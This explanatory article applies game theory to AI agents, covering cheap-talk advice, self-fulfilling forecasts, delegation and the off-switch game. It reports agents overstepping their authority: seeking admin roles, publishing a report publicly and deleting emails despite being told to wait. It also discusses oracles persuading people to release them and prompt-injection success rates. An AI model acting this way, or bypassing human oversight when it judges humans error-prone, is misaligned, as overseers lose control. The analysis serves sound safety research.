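# Game theory for AI agents that act in the world

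## What changes in a game when an AI system can act?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out in 1944, and economists have since used it to analyse problems such as auctions and price wars. Most of the theory assumes that somebody has already listed the players and what each can do. This is easy for a card game but much harder for software with a payment account and internet access.

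Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs OpenAI's safety committee, told WIRED in April 2025 that AI agents that can act call for a new game theory. He said that risk grows when models are no longer "contained boxes" and have end-effectors, the parts through which a system changes its surroundings. A robot's gripper is an end-effector and, by extension, so is a command line or an email account. Kolter added that outsiders can take over an agent. Two months earlier, in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), he had called prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the agent reads, the single blocker to widespread use of agents.

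Whether AI agents that act require new theory depends on what existing game theory covers. One small game can show most of the existing theory's vocabulary.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two traders have agreed to swap goods by post. Each can send what they promised (cooperate) or send an empty box (defect). Neither sees what the other did until the parcels arrive. In each cell below, the first number is the first trader's payoff and the second is the second trader's.

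| | Second trader cooperates | Second trader defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First trader cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First trader defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The traders are the *players*, and cooperating and defecting are their *actions*. The numbers are *payoffs*, which measure how good an outcome is for a player and are supposed to include everything that player cares about, such as a bad conscience. *Information* is what a player knows when choosing. Here, each trader knows the table but nothing about the other's parcel.

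A *strategy* is a plan for what a player will do in every situation that could arise. When both players move once, without seeing the other's move, a strategy is just an action or a random choice between actions. But if the second trader can open the first parcel before posting anything, that trader still has two actions but now has four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first trader, or do the opposite.

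*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a game of this kind as a triple (N, S, u). N is a finite set of players. S gives each player a finite set of strategies. The function u assigns every player a number for each combination of strategies the players might pick.

If the second trader cooperates, the first gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the second trader can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium* of this game, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either trader could go from 3 to 4 by sending an empty box. John Nash proved that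 every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, and *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) calls the concept the cornerstone of non-cooperative game theory for that reason. His proof does not guarantee that an equilibrium will be good for the players, as this game shows.

Repetition can give the traders a reason to cooperate. Suppose they swap parcels every month, and after each swap there is a probability δ that they will trade again. Each adopts the strategy "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". A trader who cheats gains 1 today (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1−δ), so cheating brings no net gain if 2δ/(1−δ) is at least 1, or equivalently if δ is at least one third. Cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Defecting every month is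 also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible without ensuring it. If both traders know which swap is the last, the standard argument for cooperation fails, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. This reasoning assumes that players look past the next move. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the point to language models. An agent that only predicts its opponent's next action and picks the best reply to it should not be expected to find equilibria that depend on future rewards and punishments. Agents that guess at the opponent's whole strategy do better, and the paper proves that under fairly mild conditions their play approaches a best response over time.

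### Contained models and acting agents

Suppose the first trader consults an AI system, and its output is "send an empty box". If the system is a *contained model*, it affects the world only through people who read its answers and decide what to do. The trader therefore still has the full parcel and must decide what to send. If the system is an *acting agent*, its outputs take effect without a person carrying them out, so the empty box is already in the post.

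Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make nearly the same distinction. They use "mediated" for settings where a system can affect the outside world only through human intermediaries, and they contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, describe the difference in terms of harm. A chatbot often does damage when a person runs malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website directly.

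A contained AI system can still be powerful, because advice that enough people follow can affect the world more than a robot arm can. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the efficacy of AI systems from E.0 to E.5. They give E.4 to a system with comprehensive influence over a mediated setting, but only E.3 to a machine that acts directly on physical objects with a constrained set of abilities. They offer the grades as rough heuristics, and the ordering matters more than the exact numbers.

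Containment also depends more on how a model is installed than on the model itself. The same model can answer questions in one product and spend money in another, depending on the tools its developers have attached, and it stays contained only as long as those tools work as intended. When OpenAI's bots escaped a cybersecurity test, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blamed neglect of very basic engineering practices and rejected the idea that the models had any intent of their own.

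### Three scales

Most systems in use in 2026 fall between the two definitions. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) argue for describing agents along several continuous dimensions rather than ranking them on one. Three dimensions are especially useful for game theory: how far an agent's effects need a person's approval, how reversible those effects are, and how wide a range of moves the agent has. All three appear among the risk factors in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA.

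Human approval determines who makes the move in a game. When a person must approve an action, the agent only proposes it, and the person makes the move. IMDA describes four arrangements, ranging from a human who reviews every action to one who only observes and perhaps audits afterwards.

That is so on paper, but approving actions is tedious, and IMDA warns that constant requests lead to fatigue and to people trusting the machine by default. In the *Fireside Chat*, Kolter argued that the leading labs were not giving their agents full autonomy and that developers want limits on what most agents may do. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied by describing an agent he had built, which required him to press a key before it ran each command on his computer. He suggested that the obvious next step was to remove the key press. Kolter did not think this would amount to full autonomy, since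 an agent could still lack access to, for instance, its own code.

Usage data gives some support to both men. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. So users do tend to stop approving each action as they gain experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise, with less checking beforehand and more stepping in when something goes wrong.

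Stepping in afterwards helps only if the action can still be undone, so reversibility needs its own scale. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, where mistakes are easy to fix, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Contracts and sales are even harder to reverse because they create obligations to others. In a game, an irreversible move changes the situation the other players face, whereas a move that can be freely cancelled is close to an announcement, and they may reasonably wait to see whether it stands.

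Irreversible moves seem to be rare so far. In the same study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through its public interface, and judged that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. These figures warrant some caution because Claude did the classifying, the data come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. Humans were also involved less often in difficult work, in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest.

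The third scale, range, corresponds to the set S in the formal definition. An agent that can only read a database has fewer moves than one that can also write to it. Both have far fewer than an agent that can operate a computer's screen and keyboard. IMDA points out that such an agent can do whatever a person could do at the same machine.

### Four systems on the scales

ChatGPT in an ordinary conversation ranks lowest on all three. The reader receives only text and the like, has to carry out any suggestion themselves, and loses nothing by ignoring it. The product as a whole ranges higher. Staufer and colleagues observe that its single chat window covers everything from plain question-answering to autonomous action on the web, so users may not realise when a request will have consequences outside the window.

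Shopping agents differ mostly in whether the user must approve a purchase. ChatGPT's agent mode asks the user before checkout. In October 2026, Shopify added a checkout in which the agent prepares the purchase and the buyer approves it, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, had no such approval step when Staufer and colleagues surveyed it at the end of 2025, and ran on its own once the user started it. A purchase is partly reversible, since many shops give refunds. The range of moves is moderate and depends on the retailer. Some retailers admit shopping agents while others, including Amazon, block them, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports. One player's decision therefore determines what another player's agent can do, which the plain triple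 (N, S, u) can't represent unless the game includes the blocking as an earlier move.

A coding agent with internet access, such as Claude Code, has the widest range of actions of the four, because it can write programs that do things nobody had listed when the session began. The user chooses how many of its steps need approval, from all of them to none. Whether an action can be undone varies within a session. A programmer can restore an edited file in seconds, but cannot recall data that the agent has sent to a stranger's server.

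A factory robot almost reverses this profile. It works without anyone approving each weld, and the steel plates it cuts can't be made whole again, so it scores high on the first two scales. Its range, though, may be a few dozen motions inside a cage. Some uses of language models have begun to approach this profile. One cluster in Anthropic's sample consisted of calls to move containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory. But its average autonomy score was low, at 2.9 out of 10, and Anthropic cannot tell which actions in its data are simulated.

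Game theory can in principle be applied to all four positions. A game theorist can model a robot with thirty motions and a known purpose using the ordinary triple, and the fact that it is a machine makes no difference. Modelling gets harder towards the other end, where moves are many, hard to undo and free of human approval, because the triple has to be complete before anyone can compute an equilibrium. Payoffs are a further problem. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that machine learning can open a gap between what standard economic models predict and what an agent does, even though systems built to optimise an objective look like ideal subjects for those models. Existing tools can handle some of that gap. For example, the proof about reasoning agents mentioned earlier has an extension in which each agent has to learn its own payoffs from noisy private experience. It is less clear that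 existing tools can handle the other entries below.

| Textbook assumption | How acting agents strain it |
|---|---|
| The set of players is fixed | An outsider can enter mid-game by planting instructions in something the agent reads. |
| Every possible move is on a list | An agent that writes and runs code can make moves its designers never thought of. |
| Strategies are private | Other players may be able to read, copy or test the program that will do the choosing. |
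| The rules settle who can commit to what | An agent may build its own commitments, for instance by locking money into a program. |
| Payoffs are known | Training leaves even the developer unsure what the agent is pursuing. |

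## Is a model that only answers questions outside the game?

A developer could try to avoid most of these problems by giving the system nothing to act with. The idea is older than today's language models. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. In the terms used here, an oracle is a contained model, though writers on the subject usually imagine one far more capable than any person. The paper found considerable problems with various ways of controlling an oracle, and concluded that one might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

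The main difficulty is that answers have effects too. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) illustrate this with a very simple model in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs earn an ordinary reward, but at least one would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release earns the highest reward. An oracle that maximises reward picks that output, however secure its computer is. The assumption that such an output exists is deliberately pessimistic, and Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that nobody knows how easily a machine could persuade people. They mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor. The "oracle" got out surprisingly often, though this is weak evidence about machines.

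Release is an extreme case, though. An oracle that gains nothing from being released may still benefit if its reader makes one choice rather than another, and economists have had a theory of that situation since 1982.

### Advice as cheap talk

An answer is *cheap talk* if it binds nobody and affects payoffs only through what the listener then does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information can get through when the adviser and the listener want slightly different things. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the example of an adviser who knows the right amount to spend on a public project but favours spending a bit more.

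Let θ be the right amount, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The model knows θ and the person doesn't. The model sends a message, and the person chooses an amount a. The person's loss is (a − θ)² and the model's is (a − θ − b)², so the model's preferred amount is always b above the person's. Both know b, the model's bias, which might come from a developer who earns a commission or from training that rewarded slightly the wrong thing.

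Suppose the model reports the state θ exactly and the person believes it. If θ is 0.5 and the model's bias b is 0.1, the model prefers the person to choose 0.6, so it reports 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the person learns to subtract 0.1 from every report, the model reports 0.7. Any other code that identifies each state exactly has the same problem, because the model can use the words for the state that is b higher. Exact truth-telling is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

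Vague messages can survive, because a large exaggeration may overshoot what the model wants. Suppose there are only two, "low" for states below some point x and "high" for states above it. A person who hears "low" does best to choose the middle of that range, x/2, and a person who hears "high" chooses (1 + x)/2. For the split to hold, a model that finds itself exactly at x must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred amount must lie halfway between the two responses:

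x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the split comes at 0.3, and the person chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is 0.2, the ideal choice for the model is 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to that ideal than 0.65, the model truthfully reports "low".

When b = 0.1, a third message cannot fit. The same calculation at each boundary shows that every interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, so three intervals would have lengths of ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. Once b reaches 0.25, even two do not fit, and the person learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that under standard assumptions every equilibrium divides up the states in this way. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in the proof and confirmed the theorem in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

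The person's expected loss follows from the lengths. The state falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and the average squared error there is ℓ²/12, so each interval contributes ℓ³/12. Adding these up for N messages gives

expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the person would lose if the N intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. For b = 0.1 and N = 2, the total is 0.0308, and *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same figure for this case.

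| Bias b | Most messages that can survive | Person's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |

Advice from a model with a bias of 0.1 thus reduces the person's expected loss by about 63%. The model's own expected loss is the person's plus b², or about 0.041. It would fall to 0.01 if the model could bind itself to tell the truth and the person knew it was bound.

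These are the best cases. Sobel points out that there is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the person ignores every message, so the model has no reason to send an informative one. This is true even when b is zero.

One way to get more information from a biased adviser is to ask a second adviser who also knows θ. Sobel shows that if both biases are small, the person can respond to contradictory reports in a way that neither adviser likes, so honest reporting by both can be an equilibrium. But a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one adviser lying alone, and two copies of the same model might well lie together.

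Random errors in transmission can improve communication. Blume and colleagues let a random message replace the intended one in 1 case out of 126. With b = 0.1, a third message can then carry information, and the person's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. This happens because a person who allows for errors reads a low message as meaning something a little higher, which is closer to what the model wanted. The gain is tiny here, but when b is between 0.25 and 0.5, noise makes some communication possible where there would otherwise be none.

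All of this assumes that the model has a settled preference about what people do, and that people know its bias. Users of a real system seldom know whether it has such a preference or what its bias is. The theory also applies only to cheap talk, not to claims the speaker can prove. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove a minimum level of skill by playing. An oracle can similarly support an answer with a proof that its reader can check. Forecasts fall in between, since nobody can check them when they are made but anyone can grade them later.

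### Forecasts that make themselves true

Grading the model's forecasts seems to avoid the bias. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for grading forecasts that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The quadratic rule, for example, sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects the smallest penalty by saying 30%. If a developer trains the model only on such a rule, its reward no longer depends directly on what the reader does.

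The argument works for rain because a forecast doesn't change the weather. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they aim to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats such effects as normal whenever a prediction concerns people. Sometimes the effect is the purpose of the prediction, as when a doctor predicts an illness in time to prevent it.

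Suppose all of a bank's depositors read the oracle's forecast. If it puts the chance of a run below one half, they mostly stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If it says one half or more, many rush to withdraw and the real chance is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% are therefore both accurate. Under the quadratic rule, each has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and every other forecast does worse. The rule gives the oracle no reason to prefer either, so whatever determines its choice also determines whether the bank will probably survive. An auditor who later compared forecasts with results would find nothing wrong in either case.

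The tie depends on the two probabilities being symmetrical around 50%. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% after a low forecast and 98% after a high one. The expected penalties for honest forecasts are then 0.09 and about 0.02, so a forecaster trained only to be accurate does better by giving the high forecast and making a run likely, because the outcome is then easier to predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring forecast is usually false, unlike those discussed so far. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after it is announced. In their own bank-run example, depositors respond gradually, and there are three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected penalty of 0.09. The best-scoring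 forecast is that a run is certain, which has an expected penalty of only 0.054. It is false, because announcing it raises the real chance of a run to 94.6% rather than 100%, and it is ruinous for the bank.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast earns the highest expected score when forecasts don't influence outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there is some situation where forecasts do influence outcomes and the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after the world responds to it. This can happen even when there is only one fixed point and the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome zero probability. In simulations with simple, made-up responses to forecasts, errors of more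 than 5 to 10% were common. Nobody knows how strongly real readers would respond, so these figures show only that the problem need not be small.

Some forecasts make themselves wrong by changing how people act. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, give the example of an election forecast that sets off an underdog effect and changes who turns out to vote. An accurate forecast still exists if the public's response varies smoothly with the forecast, but there may be none if the response jumps. For example, if a bank were 95% likely to fail after a forecast of low risk and 5% likely to fail after a forecast of high risk, every forecast would be wrong.

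### Remedies and their price

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random draw follows each answer. Usually the oracle switches off with no reward, and only then do people read its answer. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. Since the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. If depositors would stay calm without seeing a forecast, it forecasts a 5% chance of a bank run, and publishing that figure keeps them calm.

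The drawback is that the model predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and people then read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. So a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true for this company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the network was not trained to find that number.

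The scheme also has practical limits. It works only for questions that an automatic system can score. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be prepared to carry out the treatment even if they never see the answer. If the answer is hidden, they also must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then be predicting a world that the second has influenced.

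Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose from a short list of answers believed to be safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to talk anyone into releasing it. It doesn't solve the bank problem, where a bare "yes" or "no" is enough to start or prevent a run, and they warn against questions where answering makes an unlikely outcome likely. People can also exceed the limit by accident. If 5-bit messages are safe and people combine the answers of two oracles, they are reading 10 bits, which may not be safe.

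Changing the scoring rule can help, but only for yes-or-no questions. If there is a limit on how strongly the world responds to forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues can build a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as anyone likes. However, the stakes become very uneven. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars riding on accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. The rule also gives either the highest or the lowest of several honest forecasts the best score, so the forecaster has a reason to pick an outcome. They prove that with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth.

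Another approach is to train the forecaster without rewarding its influence. At each step, the training procedure treats the last outcome as given and adjusts the forecast towards it. A forecast that this process leaves unchanged is *performatively stable*, and Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining reaches one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to any learning method whose average regret, compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, shrinks to zero. In Oesterheld and colleagues' setting, the stable forecasts are exactly the honest ones, so training this way removes the incentive to steer the outcome.

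Requiring a forecast to be stable doesn't stop it from steering the outcome. A forecaster that first puts the chance of a bank run at 40% settles at 5%, while one that starts at 60% settles at 95%. Nobody chose the run in the second case, but it is just as likely as if someone had. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where methods that search for stable models end up at the worst model available, when error includes the effects of the model's own influence. Stability is therefore a standard of honesty, and a stable forecast can still lead to a bad outcome.

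### One reader and many

Containing a model removes its direct effects. It can't post the empty box or move the money, and the person has the last move. This protects a single reader who understands the game, because they can always ignore the answer. No equilibrium of the cheap-talk game therefore leaves them worse off on average than having no adviser, and no loss in the table above is greater than 1/12. A reader who takes every report at face value in effect lets the model act, and whether that is worse depends on b.

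This protection fails in a bank run because the forecast has many readers. Each depositor who sees an accurate forecast of 95% is right to withdraw, since anyone who ignored it alone would lose. Yet all of them might have kept their savings if the forecast had been 5%. The depositors are playing a game with two equilibria, one in which they stay calm and one in which they panic, and each can infer from the forecast which one the others are likely to play. Trivedi and colleagues warn more generally that where several equilibria are possible, details such as the timing and scale of a system's release may decide which one a society ends up in.

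How much influence an oracle still has therefore depends on how many people consult it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, in which a predictor gets better at matching the world, from steering, in which it moves the world towards its predictions. The paper also reviews *performative power*, a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. An oracle has almost no performative power if only ten depositors out of a million consult it, but a great deal if most of them do, even if its answers are the same. A developer can reduce that power by restricting who sees the answers, but then fewer people benefit from them.

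## When is it better to let an AI act than to take its advice?

Keeping the final decision protects the person being advised, but it wastes information. In the cheap-talk example, a model with a bias of 0.1 has exact information about the right amount, but its advice can convey at most whether that amount is low or high. The person could instead let the model spend the money and accept that it will always spend 0.1 too much.

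*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) does better to let a better-informed agent decide than to ask it for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

In the example, a model with authority over the decision chooses θ + b, so the person's loss is b² whatever θ is. If the person guesses without help, their average loss is 0.083.

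| Bias b | Loss with advice | Loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The loss formula for advice explains the pattern. Its second term, b²(N²−1)/3, is at least b², the loss from delegation, when N, the number of messages, is two or more. Delegation is therefore better whenever advice can carry any information. The model's choices are slightly off, but because they use everything it knows, they are less coarse than the choices a person makes from advice, which are right on average. Delegation remains better until b reaches about 0.289, where b² equals the loss from guessing. Above that, the person should decide alone.

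As a compromise, a person could let the model propose an amount but keep a veto. Dessein found that a veto typically makes the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. For example, suppose that refusing leaves spending at a default of 0.5, the right amount is 0.55, and the model wants to spend b = 0.1 more than that, or 0.65. If it proposes 0.65, the person works out that the right amount is 0.55 and refuses, because 0.5 is closer. So the model proposes 0.71, as it would if the right amount were 0.61, and the person accepts. Spending is then 0.16 above the right amount, compared with 0.10 if the person had no veto. A person who expects this trick also has to doubt honest proposals of 0.71.

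An approval prompt is a veto of this kind. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models AI as a consultant that only exchanges messages with its user, and extends the model to systems that act, as long as the user can veto the action. But a user who can only accept or refuse an action has fewer options than one who gets advice and can use it however they like, and Dessein's result suggests that this difference matters.

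Later work narrows the case for delegation. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears a junior official's advice through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the reports, which makes honesty easier to sustain, and for some degrees of conflict this arrangement works better than delegation. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* considers experts who choose what to investigate. An expert with authority learns only which action they prefer. In some problems, an expert who has to give advice instead gathers information that is equally useful to both sides, and advice then works better than delegation. Research agents that decide what to look up are in much the same position.

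Delegation can lose its advantage over advice when the decision is yes or no. Suppose a project is worth v to the person and v + b to the model, and only the model knows v. If the model has the authority to decide, it goes ahead whenever v is above −b. If it only advises, it recommends going ahead in the same cases, and when b is small, the person does best to follow the recommendation.

### Where AI agents break the assumptions

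Dessein's comparison requires the principal to know b, but users of real systems seldom know it and judge it poorly. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden aim to promote an inferior option. These advisers multiplied the odds that participants preferred that option by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two kinds of biased adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one.

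Uncertainty about the bias b weakens the case for delegation because the loss from delegating grows with the square of b. Suppose b is 0.05 in nine cases out of ten and 1 in the tenth. The expected loss from delegating is then 0.102, which is worse than the loss from guessing, even though the average bias of 0.145 looks safe.

The example also limits the model to one kind of move, picking an amount. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked both actions. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon found that agents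 exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs.

Outsiders can change the bias after the principal has delegated, because an attacker whose prompt injection succeeds in effect chooses b. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% of attempts succeeded with its own automatic review and 19% with full access. The example also leaves out rivals, whom a principal might hope to influence through the instructions it gives its agent.

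### An agent that somebody can stop

Dessein's agent knows everything relevant but wants something slightly different from what the principal wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the opposite case, a robot that wants only what the human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering a particular action and moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

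Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which, and the robot knows only the odds. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for a human who never errs, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the human will use it only if the action is bad.

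People do err. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and good is more likely than bad, it should wait only if e is less than 1 − p. That is, it should ask only someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% confident would bypass anyone who errs more than one time in twenty, and this is as true of misplaced confidence as of the justified kind.

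Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

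They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Let the robot's belief about the action's value be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let π(u) be the probability that the human allows an action worth u. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the human's decisions closely follow the action's real value. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike.

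A designer could make the robot permanently unsure, so that it always defers to its users, but this would make it less useful. In the calculations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

Standard game theory can model all of this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts the problem in a standard form in which Nature, a fictitious player, draws the value of the action, and only the human learns it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a signal, which the robot uses to estimate the human's preferences. Here too, the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, and with a fallible human it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

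The game assumes that a robot with a reason to wait will wait. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles, the agent appears to have lost that instruction when it compressed a very large inbox to fit its working memory, and it began deleting emails. It carried on after she told it to stop from her phone, and she had to run to the computer. This failure required no incentive to resist shutdown, because an off switch that is only a sentence in an agent's memory can be lost.

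### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that the robot may then do best to act without asking, even if it shares the human's aims and the human is perfectly rational.

In the paper's main example, an agent has obtained code for deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The code is either legacy or modern, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

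| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human can't infer from a request whether the code is legacy or modern, and does best to approve only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still approves only on version 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Asking about legacy code gains nothing because it is fairly safe on either version, and the human can now infer from a request that the code is modern.

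If the agent could state the type of code each time it asked, the human could approve exactly the two good combinations. The average payoff would be 2, and the agent could always ask without lowering it. Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always ask without loss in any such game if it can communicate everything it has observed. If it can't, giving the human more information still never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can reduce human control. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the human the exact version raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but makes the best agent ask less often. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which adding one possible message takes the agent from always asking to almost never asking.

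### Actions that cannot be undone

In the worked example, a bad action causes a loss of 10 that no one can reverse. If someone can undo the action, only the repair counts as a loss. If L is the final loss from a bad action and everything else stays the same, acting at once is worth 6 − 0.4L, and waiting for a human with error rate e is worth 6 − 6e − 0.4eL.

| Final cost of a bad action, L | Value of acting at once | Waiting is the best choice if e is below |
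|---|---|---|
| 1 (easily undone) | 5.6 | 6% |
| 10 | 2 | 40% |
| 100 (a disaster) | −34 | 13% |

When an action is easy to undo, a human who errs more than about 6% of the time isn't worth consulting, because the agent can try the action and reverse it if it turns out badly. This assumes that somebody notices the problem in time. At L = 10, it makes sense to consult even a rather unreliable human. At L = 100, the agent shouldn't act without asking, and if the human isn't fairly reliable, it is better not to act at all.

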